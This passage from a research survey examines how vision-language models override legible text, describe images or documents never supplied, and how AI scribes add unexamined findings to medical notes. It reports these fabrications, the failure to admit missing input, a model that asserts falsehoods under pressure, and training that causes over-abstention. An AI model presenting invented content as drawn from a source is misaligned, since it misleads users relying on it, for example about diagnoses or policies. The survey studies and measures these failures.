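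On clear signs, the rate at which models gave the conventional spelling ranged from 8 per cent (Gemini 3.1 Flash) to 59 per cent (InternVL3-38B). These are shares of all the signs, so they are far higher than the equivalent figures for FaithC4. The difference is mostly by design, since every image has one obvious word to restore and a scene that supports it, and the rates provide little evidence about ordinary photographs.

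The more informative experiment left the sign unchanged and painted everything around it grey. This reduced the share of signs that GPT-5.2 rewrote from 30 to 11 per cent, and the share that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote from 12 to 3 per cent. Since the sign itself was the same, the surroundings must have caused much of the rewriting. Blurring the word raised GPT-5.5's rate from 19 to 40 per cent. Both changes are in the direction that Bayes' rule predicts, with less rewriting when the prior is weaker and more when the evidence is weaker.

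Reasoning before answering had helped with the questions about scientists, but it didn't help here. The version of Qwen3-VL-8B that writes out its reasoning rewrote 38 per cent of the signs, against 19 per cent for the ordinary version, though the largest Qwen model showed no such difference. One sign read "uher". The reasoning version transcribed the word correctly, then questioned it and answered "usher", while the ordinary version answered "uher".

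### When a plausible mistake comes from the image

A fluent mistake is not necessarily a guess. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) tested whether such mistakes are guesses, using five vision-language models and two older programs, Tesseract and Kraken, on printed editions of Ancient Greek and Arabic texts.

Their first experiment is consistent with FaithC4. Scrambling the letters as thoroughly as possible raised the median character error rate of the vision-language models by 13 to 42 percentage points in Greek and 11 to 26 in Arabic, compared with 3 to 6 points in both languages for the older programs. Reordering whole words had little effect, so the models seem to rely more on expectations about spelling than about grammar. Karamolegkou and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the models may have made some of these errors because they struggled to read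 unfamiliar letter sequences, not because they replaced them with more plausible ones.

They also counted how often a misread word on the real scans came out as another real word. The vision-language models did this 27 per cent of the time in Greek and 45 per cent in Arabic. The figures for Tesseract were 21 and 34 per cent, even though it has almost no language prior. Many words look alike, so a program that confuses two letters will often produce a real word by accident.

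To separate guesses from misreadings, they measured *image gain*, which is how much the image adds to the probability of each token the model wrote:

gain(t) = log p(t | image, prompt) − log p(t | prompt)

Here t is the token, and both probabilities are conditioned on the transcription so far. A gain of zero means the token was just as probable without the image, which is what we would expect if the model were guessing.

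In Greek, the errors of the specialised model olmOCR-2-7B are consistent with guessing. When it substituted a different word, the median gain was 0.17, which means (taking natural logarithms) that the image made the wrong token only about 1.2 times as probable. Its small slips over accents and similar marks had a median gain of 1.40. Qwen3-VL-8B's substituted words in Greek depended on the image more than its small slips did, with median gains of 1.97 (about seven times as probable) and 1.30. In Arabic, substituted words had a lower median gain than small slips in all three models tested, but the image still made them at least four times as probable.

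A plausible error therefore does not by itself prove that the model guessed. With the faint scan of the travel policy, for example, the model combines reading and guessing. It gives 14 days a probability of 25 per cent without the scan and 74 per cent with it, so the wrong answer "14" has an image gain of about 1.1. The model arrives at 14 only with both the scan and the prior. Without the prior, it would answer 17.

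A low gain is also ambiguous. Correctly transcribed Greek tokens had median gains of only 0.45 to 1.12, because the second half of a sentence is often easy to predict once a model has read the first half from the page.

Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026), in *DiploMat*, estimated how many plausible errors would occur by accident. They assembled false equations such as 37 × 9 = 533 from recorded handwriting and asked models to transcribe them. A model that writes 333 may have corrected the product, or it may only have mistaken a 5 for a 3. So they replaced the arithmetic sign with a meaningless triangle, recorded which digits each model confused, and calculated how often such confusions would make a false equation true.

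Nine of the ten open models repaired false sums far more often than this, by factors of about 7 to 20. Among newer commercial models, GPT-6 Luna made 31 repairs in 900 readings, against 4 expected from its ordinary confusions. Claude Opus 5.5 made 11 against an expected 1.6, in a test that the researchers added afterwards. GPT-6.1 Sol made 10 against an expected 2.9, too few to show whether it has the same tendency. The effect persists in current models, but in the best of them it occurs in only about 1 per cent of readings.

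All ten open models were also more likely to repair a digit when transcribing the whole sum than to misread the same handwritten digit when asked for it alone. This is good evidence that the models override what they can read, because the pixels are identical and only the question has changed. When given the false sums as typed text, the models copied them almost perfectly, repairing at most 0.7 per cent. They seem to favour the arithmetic over the written digits only when the digits are in an image, which is less certain evidence than typed text even when the handwriting is clear.

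### Attempts to fix it without retraining

Lee and colleagues tried to prevent these errors by telling two models not to correct anything and warning them that the page might contain typos and scrambled words. These instructions removed roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the added errors, but they also raised Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on unaltered pages from 0.29 to 0.66 per cent.

Karamolegkou and colleagues tried methods that intervene as the model generates text, and none gave consistent gains across models and languages. One, called M3ID, compares the model's scores for each possible token with and without the image, and adds a multiple of the difference. This favors tokens that the image makes more likely, so the method can't be expected to remove a mistake that the image itself supports. M3ID lowered the median character error rates of the two general-purpose Qwen models by 1.1 and 1.7 points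 in Greek, but raised them by 7.8 and 2.9 points in Arabic. A related method, VCD, compares against a noisy copy of the image instead of no image. It had no clear effect on the same models in Greek, and lowered their median error rates by 3.0 and 0.5 points in Arabic.

Forbidding the models to write characters from other alphabets raised the error rate in Greek by 12 to 75 points. In Arabic, it made little difference to four models but made the fifth far less accurate.

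They also had a language model correct the transcriptions without seeing the page. This improved the output of four of the seven systems in Greek but worsened that of six of the seven in Arabic. Kraken, which had the lowest Arabic error rate before correction at 3.1 per cent, got worse by 4.5 percentage points. A model that can't see the page can only replace unlikely text with likely text. This is deliberate plausible reconstruction, though it may improve a transcription that was poor to begin with.

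Liu and colleagues found that the layers of a model that give more attention to the text in an image tend to favour the correct word, and they blended the output of the most attentive layer into the model's final output. On their benchmark of signs, labels and number plates, this raised the score of Qwen2.5-VL modestly, from 48.3 to 53.8. People score 96.8. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama compared several remedies on the false sums, and none brought more than one model below their threshold without reducing accuracy.

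Another option is to have one system transcribe the document and another interpret it. Lee and colleagues compared this approach with using a single model to extract ten-character product codes from 150 real compliance documents. Pipelines in which an OCR system read the pages and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then found the codes had a median score of 93.5 per cent, against 68.6 for models that worked directly from the page images. The comparison is uneven because the models working alone were all small. Product codes also have no default for a model to fall back on, so most of the errors can't have been reconstructions. But a pipeline does leave a transcription that someone can check against the page.

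### Why a low error rate can hide the problem

The character error rate, the usual measure of a transcription's accuracy, is the number of character changes needed to correct the transcription, divided by the length of the true text. If a model writes "30 days" instead of "17 days" in a 2,000-character travel policy, correcting it takes two changes, so the error rate is 0.1 per cent. Two wrong letters in the word "reimbursement" would give the same error rate.

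Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, found models replacing text when they transcribed records of Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. The 175 page images came from a microfilm archive that historians and human rights investigators use to establish what the state did and to whom. Qwen 3.6, a vision-language model, had a median character error rate of 1.7 per cent in its reasoning mode, compared with 5.7 per cent for the best of the older programs. On error rate alone, an archive should clearly switch to the vision-language model.

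When the researchers read the transcriptions, they found that vision-language models had replaced the names of people and countries with different ones, mostly where the text was clearly legible. The models also added names to lists of people, which in an archive like this could place someone in a document that never mentioned them. They corrected the original spelling inconsistently. Despite an instruction to preserve spelling, Qwen 3.6 changed "avejas" to the correct "abejas" (bees) but left "permamentes" as it was. A historian therefore can't assume that the spelling is either original or consistently modernised.

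Gardella and colleagues present these as examples and don't count them, so the study shows that a model with a low error rate can still make serious errors, but not how common those errors are. The older programs made more mistakes overall, including some in names, but their mistakes were more likely to be obvious, and a reader who sees a garbled name has reason to check the scan. The researchers propose marking the names, dates and identifiers in a test set and scoring them separately.

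### Gaps that a model should leave open

The failures on clear text described so far all involve *overriding*, where the evidence is on the page and the model writes something else. When a blot, a fold or a bad scan hides the text, the evidence is missing and any answer has to come from context. Lee and colleagues distinguish filling a gap the model can't see from rejecting visible evidence because it is improbable. A model that overrides clear text needs to copy what is there, but a model given a damaged page needs to say that part of the text is unreadable.

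*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces KIE-HVQA, a benchmark for the second problem. Its 400 test images show documents such as identity cards and receipts, with some characters blurred or covered. Under its rules, a model should copy clear characters, include damaged ones that a person could still recognise but identify them as damaged, and leave a space where a character is completely hidden. In the paper's example, the "t" and "i" of "Beautiful" are hidden, so the correct transcription has a gap there, even though readers can tell what the word is.

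This rule is plainly right for an identity number, because context gives almost no information about a missing digit. It may seem pedantic for "Beautiful", where context almost completely determines the missing letters.

GPT-4o averaged 30 per cent on the benchmark and Gemini 2.5 Pro 35 per cent. He and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, first on worked examples and then with a reward for treating each class of character correctly. The trained model reached 58 per cent and did about as well as before on ordinary documents. Some of that improvement probably comes from learning the answer format. GPT-4o scored only 23 per cent on the clear characters, yet it did well on standard document tests in the same paper, so poor text recognition can't explain its result. All the commercial models tested are now old, but the training result still shows that a model can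 learn to leave gaps without becoming much worse at reading.

Asking models to mark gaps is less effective. Gardella and colleagues told their models to write "[ilegible]" for unreadable text, but most still produced plausible words for a patch of microfilm that contained no readable text. The words differed from model to model, which the researchers take as a sign that they came from the models' language priors. That is likely, but the differences also mean that the models shared no single default. Such an error falls between plausible reconstruction and arbitrary fabrication, because the kind of word is predictable but not the particular word.

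Models also tend to produce text rather than return nothing when the writing system is unfamiliar. In *GlotOCR Bench* (2026), which covers a wide range of scripts, models responded with text in the wrong script 68 per cent of the time on average and returned nothing only 6 per cent of the time.

### When readers want the correction

Whether a correction is an error depends on what the reader asked for. A teacher marking a pupil's work needs to see that the pupil wrote 533 for 37 × 9, and a model that transcribes it as 333 hides the mistake. *OmniHandwritingOCR* (2026) reports models doing this with students' real work. But if the teacher asks what 37 × 9 should be, the answer is 333, and the model needs the same arithmetic that caused the transcription error. The likely word may also be more useful than the literal one to someone reading a damaged label with a phone, or searching an archive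 in which clerks spelled the same town four ways. Karamolegkou and colleagues accept that linguistic expectations can improve recognition when they add to the visual evidence instead of replacing it.

Some researchers treat correction as a skill that models lack. *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors* (2025) defines the task of finding and correcting mistakes in photographed text, and a later version, *ReViCo* (2026), describes cases where models fail at it. In one case, a sticker on some containers of black vinegar had the Chinese character for "place" (处, chù) where the writer meant "vinegar" (醋, cù). GPT-4o corrected the error, but one of the Qwen models missed it even though the vinegar was in the picture. Further training to improve correction led to better results on some images and a worse result on at least one, where Qwen3-VL-8B had corrected the text before the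 training but left the mistake uncorrected afterwards.

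## When models answer from a document or image they never received

Sometimes a model receives none of the document, because an upload failed, a link did not open, or a program passed on the question without the attachment. The model then lacks even the surrounding text it would have if only a patch of a microfilm page were unreadable. In the travel policy example with no scan, "30 days" is a sensible guess, but it becomes an error when the model presents it as the policy's content to an employee who believes the model has a copy.

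### Web addresses and bare titles

In early 2023, people often pasted web addresses into ChatGPT and asked for summaries. ChatGPT could not open web pages at the time, but it often produced a summary anyway. *ChatGPT couldn’t access the internet* (Willison, 2023) describes a test of this with four invented addresses on the news site Ars Technica, each containing a headline about Taylor Swift.

ChatGPT declined to summarise an article about Swift secretly being a panda and another about her discovering a new breed of panda, on the grounds that both were fictional. It declined a third, about Swift arguing for science education, on the grounds that the date in the address, March 2023, was in the future. The fourth address had the same headline but the date March 2021, and ChatGPT wrote a long summary of that article, including a tweet Swift had supposedly sent during a conference of science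 teachers.

None of the four pages existed, but the refusals made the summary more convincing. Willison briefly wondered whether ChatGPT could open pages after all, because it seemed to distinguish real articles from fake ones. ChatGPT's answers depended on whether the headline and date were plausible, so both the refusals and the summary came from its prior expectations.

GPT-4 also summarised the fourth address, but in its version Swift had written an opinion piece for Ars Technica. Both models described her as promoting science education, a theme anyone could infer from the address. They disagreed about the tweet and the opinion piece, details that no one could have inferred from it. In the terms used for the travel policy, the theme is a reconstruction and these details are closer to arbitrary fabrication.

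Willison suggested that doubtful users take a link the model appears to have read, add some words to it, confirm that the new address leads nowhere, and ask again. This is a simple form of evidence removal. ChatGPT later gained the ability to browse, but even in 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot handled the same request better. It reported that the article was not available and offered a summary of what other sources had written about Swift and science education.

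The AI researcher Beth Barnes described a similar error, which she called "offscreen text hallucination", in a forum post titled *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*. Her example prompt gives only the title of a blog post about language models, "The Future Of NLP" (natural language processing), and asks what the post says about the history of the field. The model replied that the post describes rapid progress over the past few decades and mentions applications such as machine translation. Barnes suspected that models learn this partly from training documents with missing text, such as text that was inside an image or that a data-cleaning program had removed.

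One reader objected that the prompt would have fooled a person too. It contains only a title, so the reader would have assumed that the task was to make up the rest. Another commenter argued that a model has to work out what kind of text it is looking at, and that "the title of a post whose body someone left out" may be a more likely explanation than "a complete post consisting of four words". A third commenter, replying to the first, agreed that the model's response was reasonable, but pointed out that people want to use models to answer questions about texts, and invented content is useless for that. This commenter suggested defining hallucination as making inferences the prompt doesn't support "when the prompt doesn't ask for it".

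The objection is a good one for this example, especially for a model trained only to continue text, because a sensible answer is the most likely text to follow such a question. We can't tell from the model's reply whether it was inventing on request, because someone would write "The post mentions" in either case.

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added an unsupported premise to simple arithmetic problems to test when models point out that information is missing. In one problem, a character called Jones has 14 items, and the problem doesn't give a price. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio" and asked for the total in dollars, the model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When it began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model answered $42. Across four models of up to 26 billion parameters, usable premises,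 such as the price, lowered the share of replies that pointed out missing information by 8 to 30 percentage points.

Madiraju accepts that going along with a user's premise can be ordinary cooperation, since the main experiment never told the models to reject one. That is a fair explanation of the $42, but it fits less well with some answers about reading passages, where models introduced the invented premise with "The passage states". A user can ask a model to assume something without wanting it to cite the passage as the source.

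A title may work in the same way as the invented price. It gives a model something to build an answer from, so the model is less likely to detect that the text is missing than it would be without a title.

### Images that were never attached

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested the same behaviour with images. They wrote 200 questions about pictures and sent them to models without the pictures. The set, called Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, handwriting, licence plates, circuit diagrams and paintings. A typical question asks what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray".

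They define a *mirage* as a description of an image that nobody supplied, given without any sign of doubt. They had GPT-5 check each reply, and counted it as a mirage if it neither mentioned that the image was missing nor expressed uncertainty.

The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60 per cent of the time on average. The researchers then added an instruction of a kind that developers often use to make models more accurate, which included the sentence "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." Most of the models then produced mirages 90 to 100 per cent of the time. The instruction implies that there is visual evidence, and the models seem to have responded to that implication.

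The same models detected missing images more often in the companies' own chat apps than through the companies' interfaces for programmers. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" to the question removed most of the apps' advantage. Software can easily generate such a line even when the upload has failed.

*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) reports rates of 57 to 75 per cent for 14 vision-language models on a separate collection of 19,004 samples that includes blank and unrelated images. The two sets of figures are broadly similar, though the tests differ too much for a close comparison. The models in the Phantom-0 test are also about a year old.

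A high mirage rate shows that models fail to report missing images, but not that they fill the gap with a default. Asked to identify the tissue on a non-existent microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with the right textbook features. Three models asked to name a celestial object answered Saturn, Mars and the Moon. Gemini 3 Pro identified the language of a newspaper as Spanish, and as Chinese on a lower reasoning setting. It also gave a Texas licence plate as BYR 3342 and the number of people in a crowd as exactly 98. The format of a licence plate is predictable, but its characters are as arbitrary as the digits of the invented form number in the travel policy example.

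Asking a model the same question many times shows which answers it favours. Asadi and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro that there was one attachment, though they had attached nothing, and asked it to describe the image and give a final diagnosis. They repeated this 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common answers, but diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases it named often included melanoma, carcinoma and a severe type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

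This is consistent with the idea that models fall back on what is usual, even though most moles are harmless, because the default depends on which images appear with this sort of question in the training data. A condition can be much more or less common there than among patients. Ahmed and colleagues argue that images tend to enter that data because they show something noteworthy.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose one mole in 1,000 is a melanoma, and a melanoma is 500 times as likely as a harmless mole to be pictured with a medical caption. There would then be 999 pictures of harmless moles for every 500 of melanomas, so about a third of the pictures would show melanoma. A model that learned this collection perfectly would greatly overestimate how many moles are melanomas.

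The people who ask also differ from the general population. Someone who photographs a mole and asks for a diagnosis is probably worried about it, and may have reason to be. The 200-run test can't separate this effect from the selection of images, because the researchers used one model and one form of question. When asked in Phantom-0 whether another missing chest X-ray had any abnormal findings, GPT-5 reported that the X-ray was normal.

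The same reasoning applies to documents. The travel policies a model learned from are mostly published ones, such as templates and the policies of universities and public bodies. If private companies tend to set shorter deadlines, the model's default could be wrong for most employees who ask about their company's policy.

### Telling a model that the image is missing

If a model treats a missing image as a request to make something up, explicitly telling it to guess should make little difference. Asadi and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.1 on three sets of multiple-choice questions covering microscopy, medicine and a range of university subjects, with all the images removed. They wrote one version of the prompt as if the images were there. In the other, they told the model that the image "has been removed" and that it should take its best guess and give its reasons.

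Accuracy was lower on all three sets with the truthful prompt. On the university questions, GPT-5.1 did better with the misleading prompt in 23 of the 30 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. The researchers conclude that the model reasons cautiously from the question when told to guess, but behaves as if it had an image when the prompt implies one. In the second case, they say, it picks up hidden patterns in the questions that help it find the right answer.

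The result counts against the view that models were guessing on request all along, because the two prompts led to different behaviour. It is weaker evidence that models have two distinct ways of working. The test used only GPT-5.1, and the truthful prompt was contradictory because it still included instructions to answer from the image. A confusing prompt could lower accuracy without any change in how the model works. The multiple-choice format also forced the model to choose an answer under both prompts.

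The forum objection holds for bare titles, since a title followed by a question might be a writing exercise. But nobody who asks about the fracture in "this chest X-ray" wants the model to invent one, so the objection does little to excuse an assistant that answers questions about a particular X-ray or policy it never received.

Barnes had also predicted that researchers would be able to distinguish copying a quotation from inventing one inside a model, because the two ought to involve different computations. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal of this kind in open vision-language models. They reworded each question several times and searched for pairs of wordings where the model gave much the same answer with and without the image in response to one, but said it couldn't answer without the image in response to the other.

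They then supplied the image for both wordings, recorded the numbers inside the model, and trained simple classifiers called *probes* to tell them apart. On radiology questions, probes that looked at one response at a time were right about 75 per cent of the time for the smaller of the two main models. A probe that used the difference between the paired responses was right 97 per cent of the time. So the model's internal state contains information about which of its answers it would still give without the image.

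Getting the same answer with and without an image doesn't quite show that the model ignored the image. If a model reads a 30-day deadline in a policy but would have guessed 30 days without it, this method would label the answer a mirage. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their label is a stand-in for something they can't observe directly. They also hypothesize that some mirages come straight from patterns in the text, while in others the model forms an internal representation of an image that doesn't exist and answers from that. They leave the causal tests to later work. If they are right, removing predictable questions from the training data would help only with answers that come from the text.

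### Headings without the sections under them

A model may also receive a document's outline without the part a question is about. This is common in *retrieval-augmented generation*, where a program searches a large document for relevant passages and gives the model those instead of the whole document. Developers often include the table of contents as well, to help the model navigate the document.

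Chudinov (2026), writing on the technology site HackerNoon, tested the effect with a proprietary 700-page technical specification called E.L.I.A. Three Claude models received two of its chapters and answered 20 questions about sections they did not have. They also received either the full table of contents or one covering only the two chapters supplied. In both conditions, the models should have acknowledged every time that the section was missing.

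| Model | Acknowledged the gap, contents list limited to supplied chapters | Acknowledged the gap, full contents list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet | 18 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Claude Opus | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The comparison is informative because the conditions in the two columns were nearly the same. Without headings, all three models nearly always recognised that they lacked the text. Adding the headings supplied none of the answers, but it was enough to make the models stop acknowledging that the text was missing. Madiraju's usable premises had a similar effect on arithmetic problems.

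Chudinov concludes that stronger models are more dangerous, because Opus, the most capable of the three, never admitted that anything was missing. With 20 questions per model, the difference between the other two models' nine and six admissions could easily be chance. Opus's zero is harder to explain by chance, but one model from one company is weak evidence of a trend.

E.L.I.A. departs from common programming conventions in several places, so questions about it can test whether models use the specification or reconstruct it from those conventions. One question asked how the specification encodes boolean values (true or false). The specification requires a single canonical value for each but names no particular bytes. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered that false is 0x00 and true is 0x01, as in many widely used languages and data formats. When Haiku received the relevant section,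 it answered correctly and cited the section.

The same thing happened with other rules. Many languages convert a small number type to a larger one automatically, whereas E.L.I.A. forbids automatic conversion. Many treat the first item in a list of named options as the default, whereas E.L.I.A. requires the programmer to choose one. In each case, models from all three companies supplied the common convention. The errors cluster on the default, as plausible reconstruction predicts. (Agreement between models would therefore be a poor sign that they were right.)

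Predictable content recurred across models, but where no convention existed the models disagreed, and the details they supplied were often unique to one model. E.L.I.A. uses "RIID" for a 96-bit identifier without expanding the abbreviation, and one of the eight models expanded it to "Reference Identifier". Opus invented a section number that fitted a gap in the numbering, and Haiku invented section codes that followed the pattern of existing ones.

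Chudinov attributes the convergence to the headings, since the models had those in common. The headings can explain why all the models answered questions about boolean values, but not why they chose 0x00 and 0x01, because the headings did not contain those values. The values more likely came from programming conventions that all the models learned in training.

The experiment used one specification, and the article gives the number of models tested as six, eight and ten in different places. The specification breaks with convention so often that it is unusually good at exposing guesses. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often models would guess at the contents of ordinary company documents, most of which follow convention.

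The wording of questions also appears to affect how often models fabricate answers. Chudinov reports fabricated answers to 27 per cent of plain factual questions, compared with 67 per cent of questions of the form "How does X work?", which assume that the document explains how X works. Limiting the table of contents to the supplied chapters reduced citations of missing sections by 86 to 93 per cent, and any developer can make that change without retraining a model.

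### What AI companies measure

AI companies run similar tests on their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one based on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. OpenAI removed all the charts and measured how often models replied deceptively, for example by answering as if the chart were there. The rate was 87 per cent for o3, an earlier reasoning model, and 9 per cent for GPT-5's reasoning version. In a related test that required a web browsing tool that did not work, the rates for the same two models were 61 and 11 per cent.

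OpenAI attributes the improvement to training GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible. It disabled tools or deleted important content from the user's request, then rewarded the model for admitting that it could not finish. Training usually does the opposite and rewards a lucky guess more than an honest refusal.

OpenAI uses "deceptive" for replies that misrepresent a model's own reasoning or actions. A reply that describes a missing chart is certainly misleading, but the evidence doesn't require such a strong word, because a model can produce this kind of reply by predicting a likely answer without first noticing that the chart is absent.

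The 9 per cent seems inconsistent with the Phantom-0 results, where GPT-5 was one of the models that averaged more than 60 per cent. The tests used different questions and judges, and the GPT-5 versions were not all the same. Another likely reason for the difference is that CharXiv without charts closely resembles the situations OpenAI used in training. On AbstentionBench, a broader test of unanswerable questions, GPT-5 declined 53 per cent of the questions it should have declined, compared with 44 per cent for o3. The training seems to have worked very well on missing charts but only modestly on the wider problem. Both models are now old, so the figures are better evidence of what training can change than of how current models behave.

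Anthropic tests for what it calls "input hallucinations", in which a model misrepresents what it has received. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial guide to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the test has two sets of 500 prompts. In one set, the task requires a tool that the model doesn't have, such as one that reads files or queries a database. In the other, the prompt refers to a missing attachment or contains an unfilled placeholder.

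Mythos Preview avoided hallucinating on 84.8 per cent of the prompts about tools and 93.8 per cent of those with missing material. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.5 and 91.8 per cent. Mythos Preview therefore invented something for 31 of the 500 prompts with missing material and Opus 4.7 for 41, a difference too small to rank the models. These rates of invention are far below those on Phantom-0, but a service with millions of users would still produce many invented attachments. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures aren't comparable, because each company wrote its own prompts and set its own rules for judging the replies.

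Newer models may not always do better. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often follows instructions to assert things it knows are false. A line stating that one image is attached, when none is, could be a mild form of the same pressure. But the card's finding comes from a different test, so it is only a reason to measure honesty under pressure and responses to missing images separately.

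### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues report the most detailed results on fixing the problem. They theorise that ordinary training never penalises a model for what it does with a missing or mismatched image. To correct this, they trained open vision-language models with a method called TIDE, which adds two stages of training.

The first stage teaches the model to match questions with images. For each question, it compares the correct image with several incorrect ones and reduces the following loss:

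L = −log [ exp(s₀) / Σ exp(sₖ) ]

Here s₀ is a score for how well the correct image matches the question, and the sum runs over the scores of all candidates, including the correct one. The loss is small when the correct image scores much higher than the rest. A model that ignores images gives every candidate the same score, so with five candidates its loss is always log 5.

The researchers prove that when a loss of this kind is added, a model that ignores images can't be optimal, as long as the images contain some information about the answers. Their proof applies when the score is the image gain of the correct answer, but in the main experiments they used a score based on the similarity between the model's internal representations of the question and the image. When they trained a model with the score from the proof, its mirage rate hardly changed, so the proof doesn't explain TIDE's results.

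The second stage trains the model on each question four times: with the correct image, with a black image, with a wrong image from the same domain (such as another chest X-ray) and with a wrong image from a different domain. The model learns to answer in the first case and to decline in the other three. The training set had 3,000 questions, which made 12,000 examples.

Ahmed and colleagues applied TIDE to ten models in 15 training runs, repeating some models with different random seeds. They then tested each on 1,000 new questions in the same four versions. On the blank and wrong images, the models produced mirages 45 to 88 per cent of the time before training and 3 to 18 per cent after. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four runs.

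| Image supplied with the question | Error | Before TIDE | After TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image, different domain | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image, same domain | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image | False abstention | 2.6% | 14.8% |

*False abstention* means declining to answer when the correct image was provided. It is the method's main drawback, and its rate varied widely between runs. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it ranged from 3.5 to 25 per cent, and the runs with the fewest mirages had the most false abstentions. An InternVL3-8B run had the lowest mirage rate of all, 2.9 per cent, but it also declined 44 per cent of the questions with correct images. Neither rate means much without the other, since a model that declined every question would have no mirages.

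Adding an instruction to abstain, without any training, had a similar drawback. It lowered Qwen's mirage rate to 7 per cent but raised false abstention to 38 per cent. Having the model first decide whether the image supported the question almost eliminated mirages but made the model decline 71 per cent of valid questions.

When the researchers retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions with their correct images, its mirage rate rose from 45 to 96 per cent. This supports their view that ordinary training, which uses only valid inputs, teaches a model always to answer. Adding blank images to the training data eliminated mirages on blank images but left the rate on wrong images at 92 per cent. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images left the overall rate at 77 per cent. Refusal seems to carry over poorly from one kind of missing evidence to another, which would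 also explain why GPT-5 improved much more on missing charts than on unanswerable questions in general.

The second stage appears to account for most of the reduction in the mirage rate. The first stage alone raised Qwen's rate from 45 to 73 per cent, so learning to match images with questions did not teach the model to decline when they failed to match. On the questions the researchers used during development, the second stage alone gave a rate of 6.1 per cent, almost the same as both stages together.

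The benefits extended to subjects not used in training. When the researchers left one domain at a time out of the second stage, the average mirage rate on the missing domain was 9 per cent, close to the 8.5 per cent of the full method. On MMStar, a separate benchmark, the rate fell from 38 to 5 per cent with no loss of accuracy. The trained models were also less affected by pressure to answer. An instruction to answer directly doubled the original Qwen's mirage rate to 90 per cent but raised the trained version's only from 14 to 16 per cent.

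The absolute figures are probably too high. A language model judged the replies using a caption for each image, and people who checked a sample agreed with only about 60 per cent of its mirage labels. For a judge that saw only the reply and used the same template as the Phantom-0 test, agreement was lower, at 48 per cent. Part of that gap comes from answers about wrong images, which Phantom-0 does not include, but Phantom-0's rates may be somewhat inflated too. The people ranked the models in the same order as the judge, so the improvement from training is more certain than the exact rates.

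Wrong images from the same domain remained the hardest case in all 15 runs. People found them difficult too, with two annotators disagreeing on 46 of 140 such items, compared with 13 of 140 with blank images. A model can recognise a blank page, or a chest X-ray sent in place of a travel policy, without knowing the question. If someone attaches another company's travel policy by mistake, the model has to find a detail that conflicts with the question, such as the company's name. If an employee asks only "What is the deadline?", the model has nothing to compare and will give the wrong deadline even if it reads the attached policy perfectly.

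## When summaries and notes add what such documents usually contain

A model can also read a document correctly and then add something that isn't in it. Suppose the employee asks for a summary of the travel policy. The summary correctly gives the deadline as 17 days, but it also reminds employees to keep their receipts, which the policy never mentions. The model added the reminder because most travel policies mention receipts.

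Medical notes are useful for studying such additions because they have a fairly fixed form and mistakes in them matter. Many doctors now use *AI scribes*, programs that turn a consultation into a draft note for the doctor to check and sign.

### A normal throat that nobody looked at

In an invented consultation, a man tells his doctor he has had a dry cough for two weeks and quit smoking last year. The doctor listens to his chest, says it sounds clear and that antibiotics won't help, and asks him to come back if he is still coughing in three weeks. The scribe produces this note.

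| Line in the note | Basis in the consultation |
|---|---|
| Dry cough for two weeks | The patient said it |
| Ex-smoker | Paraphrase of what the patient said |
| No fever or breathlessness | None: nobody asked |
| Chest clear | The doctor said it after listening |
| Throat normal | None: nobody looked |
| Probable viral infection | Inference from the remark about antibiotics |
| Review in three weeks if no better | The doctor said it |

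The model added the two lines without a basis because notes about coughs usually have them. After "Chest clear", the examination section of such a note often describes the throat next, usually as normal. The recording has no information about how the throat looked, so the model relies on its prior, as it did when there was no scan of the travel policy.

What such notes usually say is a reasonable guide to how the throat would have looked. But the line about the throat also implies that the doctor examined it. A doctor who checks a throat usually asks the patient to open wide, and the recording contains no such request. That is some evidence that the doctor didn't look, so a good note would leave the line out.

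An against-default edit can miss this kind of error. If the doctor had called the throat red, the model would probably have written "red", which would suggest that it relies on the recording. Deleting a remark is more informative. If a tester deletes the doctor's remark about the chest from the recording and the note still describes the chest as clear, that line didn't depend on the remark.

### What audits of AI scribes have found

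In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. Claude Opus 5 searched the notes for errors. It and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each suspected error, and a third model settled disagreements. At least one error survived in 31.3 per cent of the notes.

The clearest cases of reconstruction come from ten telephone consultations in which two of the scribes recorded physical examinations. In one, the doctor says they would normally examine the patient at this point but can't, yet the note has an examination section describing the patient's rash. The rash had come up in the conversation, and the scribe, following the usual form of a note, recorded it as something the doctor had observed. Fox and colleagues counted 42 findings of this type, which they estimate come from about 13 distinct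 errors. They can't give a rate because they don't know how many of the other consultations took place remotely.

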